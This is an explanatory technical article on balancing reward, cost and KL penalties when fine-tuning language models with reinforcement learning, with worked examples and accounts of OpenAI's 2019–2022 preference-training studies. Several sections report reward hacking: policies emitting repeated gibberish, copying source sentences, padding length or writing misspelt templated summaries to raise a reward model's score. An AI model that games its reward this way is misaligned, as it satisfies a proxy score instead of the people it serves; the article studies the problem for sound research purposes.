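# Balancing reward, cost and human preference when fine-tuning language models with reinforcement learning

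## How reward, cost and human preference enter one objective

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by scoring its outputs and adjusting the system so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers of language models use RL late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and to imitate a set of example answers (supervised fine-tuning). They use it to try to make the model helpful and safe, and often accurate and brief as well.

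These aims conflict. The most informative answer to a question about poisons may also be the most dangerous, and a longer chain of reasoning may solve more mathematics problems but take more compute. An RL algorithm maximises a single number, so someone has to decide how to combine scores for human preference and task completion with a penalty for harm or length. The finished model's behaviour depends heavily on that decision.

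### The policy, the reference model and the scores

In RL, the language model being trained is called the policy, π. It assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. Before RL begins, developers freeze a copy of the model, usually the supervised fine-tuned one, as the reference model, π_ref. They then measure how far the policy moves from this reference.

Human preference usually reaches the policy through comparisons. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. To turn such choices into scores, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. In the form that Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, set out, each response has a hidden score r(x,y), and the probability that an annotator prefers response y₁ to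 response y₀ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₀) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₀)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A reward model is a network that learns these scores. It is trained to minimise the Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where y_w is the response the annotator chose and y_l is the one they rejected. The loss is small when the network scores the chosen response well above the other. A gap of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that the annotator prefers the higher-scoring response, and a gap of two points to 88%. Because the loss depends only on the gap, adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt does not change the predicted choices. The zero point of a reward model is therefore arbitrary, which is harmless when the score is used as a reward but makes it awkward to set a limit on the score.

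A program can also supply the score without an annotator, for example by comparing a response with the known answer to a mathematics problem or by running unit tests on code. This is called a verified reward. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang et al., 2025) uses rules to score mathematical solutions 0 or 1 on each of correctness, conciseness and clarity.

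A cost is any quantity that training should keep low. It may be a count, such as the number of tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes), or a score from a cost model, a network that gives harmful responses high scores. Cost models can learn from people, as reward models do. For example, *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the Bradley-Terry assumption to human judgements about harm.

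Human preference can enter the objective as a reward, when annotators choose the more helpful of two answers, or as a cost, when they choose the more harmful one. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, collects both kinds of label and trains a separate model on each.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) are the algorithms most used in practice. With both, the policy writes responses, a scoring procedure scores them, and the algorithm computes each response's advantage, which is how much better the response scored than expected. The algorithm then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. PPO takes the expected score from a second network that learns alongside the policy, and it limits how far a single update can move the probabilities. GRPO needs no second network because it samples a group of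 responses to the same prompt and compares each response's score with the group's average. Under either algorithm, the score is the total reward, the single number developers get by combining all the signals.

A small example will carry the mathematics. Suppose that for some prompt only three responses exist.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward r | Cost c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
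| Careful answer | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful answer | 0.3 | 2 | 1 |

These rewards come from annotators who judged only helpfulness, so the harmful answer, which leaves nothing out, scores highest. Its cost is 1 and the other answers' costs are 0, so a policy's expected cost equals the share of its answers that are harmful.

### The KL penalty and the best policy under it

A policy that maximised only expected reward would give the harmful answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse: all probability moves to the response with the highest reward, or to a few that tie for it. This would happen even if the rewards captured human preferences perfectly, because putting any probability on a lower-scoring response reduces expected reward. In practice, the collapse makes text repetitive and less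 fluent, as earlier researchers had reported in translation, summarisation and dialogue.

The usual remedy is a charge for distance from the reference model. The measure of distance is the KL divergence,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

which is zero when the two distributions agree and becomes large when the policy puts substantial probability on responses that are rare under the reference model. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The KL-penalised objective is then

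maximise E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses, and the KL coefficient β sets the price of distance. According to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most implementations of RL from human feedback still used this penalty in 2026. Nobody sums over all possible responses to compute it. Training code samples a response from the policy and takes the difference between its log-probabilities under the policy and under the reference model, and over many samples that difference averages to the KL divergence.

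This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Fix a prompt. Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

Σ_y π(y|x) · [ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x,y)/β ].

Now define Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) and the distribution

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting π* into the sum gives KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The policy has no influence on log Z(x), and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π* itself, or, without the normalising constant,

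π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

The optimal policy reweights the reference model's responses according to their reward. One extra point of reward multiplies the odds of a response relative to any other response by e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and 7.4 at β = 0.5. A response to which the reference model gives zero probability stays at zero, whatever its reward.

In the example with β = 1, the three products are 0.2·e⁰ = 0.20, 0.5·e¹ = 1.36 and 0.3·e² = 2.22, which sum to 3.78. Dividing each product by this sum gives 5.3% refusals, 36.0% careful answers and 58.7% harmful answers. Expected reward rises from 1.10 under the reference model to 1.53, at a distance of 0.21 nats from that model. Lowering β to 0.5 raises the harmful share to 80.8%. The penalty limits the shift towards harmful answers only because it limits any shift away from the reference model.

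Instead of penalising distance, a developer can set a limit on it and maximise reward within that limit. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives both versions, though it weights the penalty by 1/β, so a larger β there means a weaker penalty. The two versions lead to the same policies. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that a policy that solves the penalised problem also solves the limited one when the limit equals the distance that policy has moved. The penalty weight β therefore sets how much extra reward justifies a given increase in distance, and the same relation between a penalty and a limit also holds when a cost is added.

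### The optimum as a Bayesian update

Korbak and colleagues point out that the formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which the probability of a hypothesis after seeing evidence (the posterior) is proportional to its earlier probability (the prior) times the likelihood of the evidence. The reference model corresponds to the prior, exp(r/β) to the likelihood, and the trained policy to the posterior.

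To make this literal, they introduce a yes-or-no variable O that stands for "this response is good" and set the probability that O = 1 for a response y to exp(r(y)). A probability cannot exceed one, so every reward must be zero or negative. Any reward with an upper bound can be shifted to meet this condition, because subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the optimum. In the example, subtracting 2 from each reward gives −2, −1 and 0. The likelihoods are then 0.14, 0.37 and 1, and the posterior is still 5.3%, 36.0% and 58.7%. Lowering β to 0.5 squares each likelihood, which is equivalent to counting the same evidence twice.

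Korbak and colleagues then show that the KL-penalised objective (at β = 1) is a lower bound on the log-probability of O = 1, and that raising the bound brings the policy closer to the posterior. This procedure is called variational inference. On this reading, the KL term helps define the target as well as keeping training stable. The reading also distinguishes two problems: the reward can misstate what people want, which makes the target wrong, or training can fail to reach a correct target.

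Even if the algebra is correct, the posterior may not be the right target. If the reward were exact, a policy that always gave the best answer would often be preferable to one that varied its answers, and a developer who valued variety could include it in the reward. The penalty for moving away from the reference model is easier to justify when the reward is only an estimate. A reward model is most accurate near the reference model, and training far from it leads to overoptimisation, where a higher score no longer means a better response. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on choosing settings such as the strength of the penalty.

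### Adding a cost by weight or by threshold

The simplest way to add a cost is to subtract it, after multiplying it by a fixed weight w that developers choose before training:

total reward = r(x,y) − w · c(x,y).

Further rewards and costs can enter in the same way, each with a weight of its own. The derivation above made no assumption about where r came from, so the optimum keeps its form, with the total reward in the exponent:

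π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( (r(x,y) − w·c(x,y)) / β ).

Because the exponential of a sum is a product, the reward and the cost contribute separate factors, which can be applied in either order. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) therefore trains a model first for reward and then for safety, which in theory has the same optimum as training for both at once.

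A weight is hard to choose in advance. It states how many points of reward offset one point of cost, and both scales are by-products of how two networks happened to train. A developer can more easily say what result would be acceptable, for example that at most one answer in ten may be harmful. That makes the cost a constraint with a threshold d:

maximise E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[c(x,y)] ≤ d.

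The limit applies to the average cost, although one might prefer to hold every response below the threshold. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* explains that many earlier methods relax this stricter requirement to a bound on expected cost. With d = 0.10, the example policy satisfies the constraint even though it gives the harmful answer one time in ten. If the costs were graded scores, many harmless responses could offset a few very harmful ones in the average.

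The arbitrary zero of a Bradley-Terry score also matters here. Adding 5 to every cost leaves the fitted comparisons unchanged but makes an easy threshold impossible to meet. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the policy to improve on the reference model's expected cost by a stated margin, so any constant added to every cost cancels. In the example, the reference model's expected cost is 0.30, so a threshold of 0.10 requires an improvement of 0.20.

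### The Lagrangian and the rule for λ

To solve a constrained problem, mathematicians attach a variable weight to the constraint, the Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0, and form the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ · (E[c] − d).

Suppose we minimise L over λ ≥ 0 for each policy. If the policy exceeds the limit, the last bracket is positive, so raising λ lowers L without bound. If the policy is within the limit, the minimum of L is the KL-penalised reward, because either λ = 0 or the constraint is exactly met and the bracket is zero. Maximising the result over policies is therefore equivalent to solving the constrained problem.

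Now exchange the order and fix λ first. The term λ·d is a constant, and the policy faces the fixed-weight problem of the previous section with w = λ. Call its optimum π_λ. Substituting it back leaves a function of λ alone, the dual function, which Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, write out in closed form:

g(λ) = β · E_x[ log Σ_y π_ref(y|x)·exp( (r(x,y) − λ·c(x,y)) / β ) ] + λ·d.

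The slope of g is d minus the expected cost of π_λ. Finding the smallest value of g by gradient descent means moving λ against that slope, and this gives the general rule for the multiplier:

λ ← max( 0, λ + η · (E[c] − d) ),

with a step size η. The multiplier rises while the cost is above the threshold, falls while it is below, and never becomes negative. (Some researchers write the constraint as a reward that must stay above a floor. The sign inside the bracket then flips.)

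The example uses β = 1, d = 0.10 and η = 1, and assumes the policy reaches its optimum after every step. At λ = 0 the harmful share is 58.7%, which exceeds the limit by 0.487, so λ rises to 0.49. The harmful share then drops to 46.6%, λ rises to 0.85, and the share drops to 37.7%. The steps shrink as the excess shrinks, and λ settles near 2.55. At that value the policy gives 11.5% refusals, 78.5% careful answers and 10.0% harmful ones, and expected reward is 0.98, down from 1.53 without the constraint.

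Chittepu and colleagues also derive the second derivative of g, which is the average variance of the cost divided by β. Variance cannot be negative, so expected cost never increases as λ rises, and a binary search can replace the gradual update. They describe the final λ as a shadow price, the economist's term for how much the best attainable objective improves per unit of slight loosening in the limit. In the example, raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.11 increases the best attainable KL-penalised reward by about 0.025, which is λ times the change of 0.01.

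### Why a multiplier finds a weight and no new policy

Exchanging the order in the last section is valid if the original problem and its dual have the same optimal value. They do when the objective is concave, the constraint is linear, and some policy keeps the cost strictly below the threshold (Slater's condition). Expected reward and expected cost are linear in the policy's probabilities because each is a sum of π(y|x) times a constant. The KL divergence is convex in those probabilities, so subtracting it makes the objective concave, with a single maximum. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives a brief proof along these lines.

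Suppose a coin toss decides, for each prompt, which of two policies answers. The mixture's reward and cost are exactly halfway between those of the two policies, and its KL divergence is at most halfway. Intuitively, this is why the Pareto frontier, the set of policies for which no objective can improve without another getting worse, never curves inward. Every point on it is therefore the best point for some set of fixed weights.

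So for each attainable threshold, there is a λ whose fixed-weight optimum also solves the constrained problem. Someone who knew beforehand that λ would end at 2.55 could set w = 2.55, train once without a constraint, and get the same 11.5%, 78.5% and 10.0%. Conversely, the optimum for a fixed weight w solves the constrained problem whose threshold equals that optimum's expected cost. No policy with an equal or lower cost can have a higher KL-penalised reward, because it would then score higher on the weighted objective. Adjusting a multiplier therefore finds the weight for a given threshold, and it can reach the same policies as fixed weights.

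In the example at β = 1, a threshold above 58.7% does not bind, so λ stays at zero. A threshold of zero has a solution, with 12.8% refusals and 87.2% careful answers, but no finite λ produces it because the harmful answer keeps some probability at every finite λ. Slater's condition fails there because no policy has a cost below zero. A negative threshold has no solution, and the update rule would raise λ without limit. Chittepu and colleagues search for λ only within a bounded interval because the best value may not be finite.

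Huang and colleagues turned the equivalence into a training method. Since g depends only on the reference model's responses and their scores, they can estimate λ before any RL, from samples collected once. In one illustration, they drew 128 responses from a 7-billion-parameter model over 1,000 prompts, and a standard optimiser converged quickly on λ for several different margins. After estimating λ, they train the policy once on r plus λ times the safety score, which is ordinary fixed-weight training.

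### β and λ have to fit each other

The optimal policy depends on λ only through λ/β and on the reward only through r/β. Changing β therefore changes the effect of the cost weight λ, even if λ stays fixed. The table gives the example's optimal policy for several pairs of settings.

| β | λ | Refusal | Careful answer | Harmful answer | Expected reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.3% | 36.0% | 58.7% | 1.53 | 0.21 |
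| 1 | 1.82 | 10.4% | 70.9% | 18.7% | 1.08 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 2.55 | 11.5% | 78.5% | 10.0% | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.0% | 18.2% | 80.8% | 1.80 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 4.6% | 85.4% | 10.0% | 1.05 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 2.55 | 5.0% | 92.5% | 2.5% | 0.97 | 0.44 |

Limiting harmful answers to 10% requires λ ≈ 2.55 at β = 1 and λ ≈ 1.82 at β = 0.5. If a team tuned λ at β = 1 and then halved β, it would get 2.5% harmful answers, a quarter of the intended limit, while tuning at β = 0.5 and then doubling β would give 18.7%, nearly twice the limit.

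The reason lies in the odds of a harmful answer, meaning its probability divided by the probability of everything else. Raising λ multiplies these odds by e^(−λ/β), so the weight that brings them down to a target is

λ = β · log( odds at λ = 0 / target odds ).

Halving β raises the starting odds from 1.42 to 4.21, because the policy follows the reward more closely, but it also doubles the effect of each unit of λ. In the example, the second change outweighs the first, so the required λ falls. As β approaches zero, the required λ approaches 1, which is the reward gap between the harmful answer and the careful one.

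The two policies that meet the 10% limit are equally harmful, but the one with β = 0.5 refuses in 4.6% of cases and the one with β = 1 in 11.5%. The looser KL penalty lets the policy move probability from refusals to careful answers, but it also lets the policy move further from the reference model. This is a gain if the reward model is reliable at that distance. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving both β and λ, so a fixed weight from one training run can be wrong for the next if the reward model changes, even if the cost model does not. A multiplier adjusts by itself, which is the main practical argument for it.

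### Where a network in training departs from the theory

The results above assume that the policy can be any distribution. A language model can represent only the distributions its parameters can produce, and expected reward is not a concave function of those parameters. For example, averaging the parameters of two networks does not produce a model that answers as one or the other with equal probability. The frontier can therefore curve inward in places, and if a threshold falls in one of them, no fixed weight will produce the best policy that meets it.

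How much is lost depends on the parametrisation gap, which measures how far the network falls short of representing an arbitrary distribution. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* that methods based on the dual find the optimal constrained policy up to this gap. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains models to write database queries, similarly proves that if the gap is zero, the original problem and its dual have the same optimal value even though the training problem is not concave. The gap may well be small for a large network, but neither theorem ensures that a given training run will find the best parameters.

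Limited training time is probably the larger difficulty. In practice the policy takes a few gradient steps, λ takes one, and each reacts to an outdated version of the other. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives a simple example in which one variable is updated to increase the product of the two and the other to decrease it. When both are updated simultaneously, they circle the solution, and their distance from it grows by about 0.5% per step at a step size of 0.1. The example is harsher than real training because it has no KL term to damp the motion. The average over all steps can still be close to the solution, but developers deploy the last model, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) adds that averaging the parameters of a large model is not feasible. A proof about the average therefore guarantees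 little about the model that users receive. Li and colleagues propose updates that anticipate the next gradient, and they prove that the final policy then comes close to the optimum, within an error that depends on the network and the estimates.

Experiments confirm that algorithms can stop short of the theoretical optimum. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains directly on comparisons and aims at the same KL-penalised objective as PPO. In 22 runs with different settings on a task of writing positive text, DPO obtained more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model. If both methods had reached the optimum, they would have obtained the same reward at each distance.

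Lu and colleagues argue that fixed weights are inadequate in this setting because they miss the regions where a network's frontier curves inward, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. In one of their methods, a person chooses the weights for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and training multiplies the total reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2 that rises when a checkpoint extends the frontier. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on mathematics problems. With weights that favoured accuracy, average accuracy along the frontier rose from 0.832 to 0.850 and average length fell from 701 to 619 tokens. With equal weights, accuracy fell from 0.832 to 0.825. The factor doesn't change the ratios between the three objectives, so the improvement cannot come from a different combination of weights. It more likely reflects how strongly the model learned at different points in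 the run. Lu and colleagues also tested a method that does change the ratios during training, and report better frontiers than three fixed settings achieved. They compared it with only those three, so another fixed setting might have done as well.

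## A preference score against a KL penalty: summarisation models and InstructGPT

Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI published three studies that each trained language models with a single reward model and a single KL penalty, so the KL coefficient β set the main balance. The models are far weaker than current ones, but later developers built on the same objective, and the studies show how the models' writing changed with β.

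### Why the KL term was there in 2019

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 language model on four tasks. In two of them, the model continued an excerpt from a book, and annotators picked the most cheerful or the most vividly descriptive of four continuations. In the other two, it summarised news articles or Reddit posts. The reward model learned from the annotators' choices through a four-way version of the Bradley-Terry loss. The researchers then rescaled its scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's own text, so β had roughly the same meaning across reward models.

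The total reward was the KL-penalised reward described in the previous section, and Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It encourages variety, as a bonus for entropy (the spread of a distribution) would. It also keeps the policy's output close to the text on which the reward model's scores are valid. On the two style tasks, the penalty was part of the task itself, because annotators judged only style and the researchers relied on the penalty, rather than human judgements, to keep the text coherent and on topic.

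They also trained a model without the penalty. Its reward was the log-odds that its text was positive, as estimated by a classifier of Amazon product reviews. In the published samples, the policy answered three unrelated excerpts with the same string: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" This is the distribution collapse described in the previous section. The average score was about +8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of being positive, although no reader would call the string cheerful.

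An entropy bonus in place of the penalty did not help much. The outputs varied a little, but they were still gibberish built from a few repeated words, with the same average score. Variety alone was not enough, then, and the policy needed a pull towards natural text. (Some later developers dropped the KL term when a program, rather than a learned model, supplied the reward.)

Because the researchers knew the classifier's score for any text, they could also test the formula for the optimal policy. They sampled many continuations from the reference model and reweighted each by exp(r/β) to estimate the highest reward attainable at a given KL divergence. A 124-million-parameter policy earned much less reward than this estimate after two million training continuations, the length of the main runs. Longer training closed most of the gap. Policies allowed to move further from the reference model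 earned more reward but wrote less natural text.

### A controller that sets β from a target distance

Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore fixed the distance and let β vary:

e_t = clip( (KL(π_t ‖ π_ref) − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 )

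β_{t+1} = β_t · (1 + 0.1 · e_t)

The first line computes the relative error and clips it to between −20% and 20%. The second raises β when the policy is too far from the original model and lowers it when the policy is too close. The target KL divergence was 10 nats for cheerful continuations and 6 for descriptive ones.

Suppose β is 0.100, the target KL divergence is 10 nats and the policy's current KL divergence is 11 nats. The error is 0.1, so β becomes 0.100 · 1.01 = 0.101. At 15 nats the raw error would be 0.5, but the clip reduces it to 0.2 and β becomes 0.102. No update can change β by more than 2%, so doubling it takes about 35 updates.

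This controller adjusts β like a Lagrange multiplier on a KL limit. The KL distance is the cost, KL_target is the threshold, and β takes the place of λ. The general rule from the previous section would add η · (KL − KL_target) to β. Within the clipping range, the controller does the same with a step size of 0.1 · β / KL_target, which shrinks as β shrinks. Both rules leave β unchanged when the KL distance equals KL_target. The controller needs no max(0, ·) because it multiplies β by a factor near one, which keeps β positive. If the policy never reaches the target distance, β decays towards zero.

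In the earlier example with three responses, the optimal policy at β = 1 is 0.21 nats from the reference model. With a target of 0.59 nats, the error is −0.64, clipping raises it to −0.2, and β falls to 0.98. If the policy reaches its optimum after every update, β keeps falling until it settles at about 0.5, where the optimal policy is 0.59 nats from the reference model.

The controller makes runs comparable, but it doesn't determine the right distance. The researchers chose six and ten nats, just as they would have had to choose a fixed β. For the summaries, they used fixed β values of 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

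### Faults that a KL penalty cannot correct

After training on 60,000 human labels, the 2019 summarisation models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Annotators preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. But they preferred the output of a fixed rule that copies the first three sentences to the models' summaries for 55% of the posts and 60% of the articles.

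Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations for the copying. They told annotators to penalise inaccuracy but said nothing about copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. When they checked the fine-tuned models' summaries, they found that 26 of 30 on Reddit and 29 of 30 on news contained only supported statements, against 6 of 30 for the original model on each task. Some annotators may also have used copying as a quick test of accuracy. In either case, the reward was at fault. The original model already copied some of the time, so a policy could copy more without producing text that was rare under the reference model.

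Starting from a different model changed the behaviour far more. When the researchers began RL from a model already fine-tuned on human-written summaries, whole-sentence copying fell to 6% for Reddit and 30% for news. Accuracy also fell, to 11 of 30 summaries for Reddit and 20 of 30 for news, because this model paraphrased badly and often swapped names. Annotators preferred the model that copied more in 80% of cases for Reddit and 74% for news. In the Bayesian reading of the previous section, changing the starting model changed the prior and therefore the posterior.

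An accident showed that the KL penalty can keep text fluent even when the reward is wrong. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced incoherent text. The same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy sought the lowest reward while staying close to natural language. Annotators had been told to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, and the model soon wrote only fluent, sexually explicit text, however innocent the excerpt. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

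### Training past the point where people agree, 2020

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, kept the form of the objective but changed the models and the data. They used models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, began RL from a version fine-tuned on Reddit summaries, and collected comparisons in large batches from annotators they trained and corrected throughout. On a test subset, annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The copying largely disappeared. Measured by shared word pairs, the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries overlapped with the post by 46%, slightly less than the supervised model's 49%. Because the starting model, the data and the model size all changed together, the improvement cannot be credited to better labelling alone.

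Three of their 1.3-billion-parameter runs shared a starting model and a reward model and differed in β:

| KL coefficient β | Final distance from the supervised model (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 |
| 0.07 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 19.0 |

Halving β multiplied the KL distance by five, so a modest change in β can produce a very different policy. The study's two final models both used β = 0.05 and ended at 18 nats (1.3 billion parameters) and 14 nats (6.7 billion).

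To find out how far a policy could safely be optimised against a reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with a range of KL coefficients against an earlier version of their reward model. Annotators then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. The researchers could therefore compare how often people preferred each policy's summaries with how often the reward model predicted they would.

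Under light optimisation, people liked the summaries more than before, but human preference peaked early. With further optimisation, it fell behind the predicted preference and then declined, while the prediction kept rising. Eventually the reward model became anti-correlated with human preference, so people tended to like higher-scoring summaries less. This is called overoptimisation, and Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI later fitted scaling laws for it.

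A policy 250 nats from the supervised model summarised a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a secretive girlfriend and a lost job followed the same template, with the same misspellings and the same closing plea for help. Unlike the 2019 gibberish, these summaries still conveyed the rough gist of the posts. The reward model, which was trained on summaries, evidently responded to content, so the policy kept the content but lost the qualities of good writing that the reward model had not learned.

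The location of the peak is specific to that reward model and training method, so it does not give a safe distance for other systems. Stiennon and colleagues had evidence of this from best-of-N sampling, which draws N summaries from the supervised model and keeps the one with the highest score. At the same average reward, people judged its summaries about as good as those from RL, but the RL policy was further from the supervised model. Best-of-N with 512 samples, for example, is only 5.2 nats from the supervised model. Some of the distance that RL covers therefore improves neither reward nor quality.

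A milder form of the same problem remained in the final models. The reward model favoured longer summaries. When annotators improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model preferred the new version only about two-thirds of the time, while people preferred it about three-quarters of the time. The trained policies wrote longer summaries than the human-written ones. Adjusting for length lowered how often people preferred the policies' summaries to the human-written ones by about 5 percentage points, to about 65% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model. Not all of the added length was a fault, because longer summaries can cover more and the annotators valued coverage.

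### The KL coefficient in InstructGPT, 2022

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method from a single task to every kind of request that customers sent to OpenAI. They fine-tuned GPT-3, the company's large language model, at 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked sets of four to nine responses, and the team trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on the rankings. Annotators preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and preferred even the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3.

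In a sweep of the KL coefficient, values of 0 and 2 both did badly, and the best values were about 0.01 to 0.02. Ouyang and colleagues trained their models with 0.02. Plausibly, 0 fails because nothing holds the policy near the reference model, and 2, a hundred times the chosen value, fails because the penalty is so strong that the reward hardly changes the policy. The best values are lower than the 0.05 used in the 2020 study, but the reward models differ in scale, so we can't tell from the coefficients alone which policy moved further.

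### The alignment tax and the pretraining loss

Even at a well-chosen β, preference training made the models worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks: SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension; HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a text; and a French-to-English translation task. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an alignment tax, and worried that a large loss would give people a reason to use models without preference training.

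Their remedy was to keep training the model on ordinary text during RL. They called the method PPO-ptx, and its objective adds a third term:

E[ r(x,y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ] + γ · E_z[ log π(z) ],

where z is a passage drawn from the data on which GPT-3 was originally trained, and γ is the weight on predicting it well. At each step, the training code computed one gradient from the RL objective and one from the pretraining text, multiplied the second by γ = 27.8 and added them. The run used eight pretraining passages for every RL response. The size of γ cannot be compared with that of β, because the two coefficients multiply quantities measured on different texts.

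The new term is a second distance penalty in disguise. If p is the distribution of the pretraining text, then

E_z[ log π(z) ] = −H(p) − KL(p ‖ π),

where H(p) is the entropy of p, which training cannot change. Maximising the term therefore minimises the divergence between the pretraining text and the policy. The order of the arguments is the reverse of that in the usual penalty. The usual penalty charges the policy for writing responses that the reference model finds unlikely, while the new one charges it for giving low probability to text that occurs in the pretraining data.

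The researchers also tried a simpler remedy, raising the KL coefficient β. This substantially lowered reward on held-out prompts and never fully restored performance on DROP and SQuAD. Using the original GPT-3 as the reference model, instead of the supervised fine-tuned model, gave similar results, so the choice of reference model does not fully explain the failure.

The likely explanation is that the two penalties apply to different text. The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model only on the policy's own responses to the RL prompts. Those prompts came from customers, and only about 18% of customers' requests involved classification or question answering. If a policy could be any distribution, as the theory in the previous section assumes, training on one set of prompts would not change its answers to others, and the tax would be small. But a network uses the same parameters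 for every prompt, so a change that raises reward on a request for a story can also alter how the model processes a passage. Raising β restrains those changes only indirectly. The pretraining term covers a much wider range of text and directly penalises worse performance on it.

In the researchers' tests, some values of γ reversed the losses on DROP and SQuAD with little reduction in reward. In the final models, PPO-ptx reduced the losses on every benchmark and beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but it still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Annotators rated the models with and without the extra term about equally, except that the larger models with the term did slightly worse on prompts written for the original GPT-3.

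### What each coefficient bought and what it cost

| Year and setting | Gain | Cost in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, no KL penalty | A classifier score of 99.97% positive | The same meaningless string for different excerpts |
| 2019, β adjusted to reach 10 or 6 nats | People preferred the cheerful continuations to the original model's in 88% of cases and the descriptive ones in 86% | Less reward than a longer distance would have allowed |
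| 2020, β = 0.05 | The 1.3-billion-parameter model beat human-written summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size | Longer summaries |
| 2020, β low enough to reach 250 nats | A higher score from the reward model | Misspelt summaries built from one template |
| 2022, β = 0.02 without pretraining text | Strong human preference over GPT-3 | Losses in reading comprehension and translation |
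| 2022, larger β without pretraining text | Partial recovery on the benchmarks | Much less of the reward that the training was for |
| 2022, β = 0.02 with γ = 27.8 | Smaller benchmark losses at almost the same human preference | Extra computation, and some remaining losses |

The contractors' instructions, rather than β or γ, determined how far InstructGPT would go in helping with a harmful request. When the contractors ranked responses for training, they put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues reversed that order for the final evaluation. The trained model followed most instructions even where the result could do harm. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but was much more toxic than GPT-3 when asked for toxic text. Because a single reward model combined helpfulness and harmlessness into one score,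 there was no separate weight on harm to raise, and a different balance would have required new comparisons.

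## Measuring overoptimisation with a gold reward model

OpenAI's 2020 summarisation study used human judgements to show that too much training against a reward model can make summaries worse. Such judgements are expensive, and fitting a formula to the effect takes many of them, for many reward models and at many distances from the initial policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by using a large reward model in place of human judges.

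### A reward model in place of annotators

The large model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work. Gao and colleagues called it the gold reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They sampled pairs of responses to the same prompt, scored them with the gold model, and recorded the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They held out 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest.

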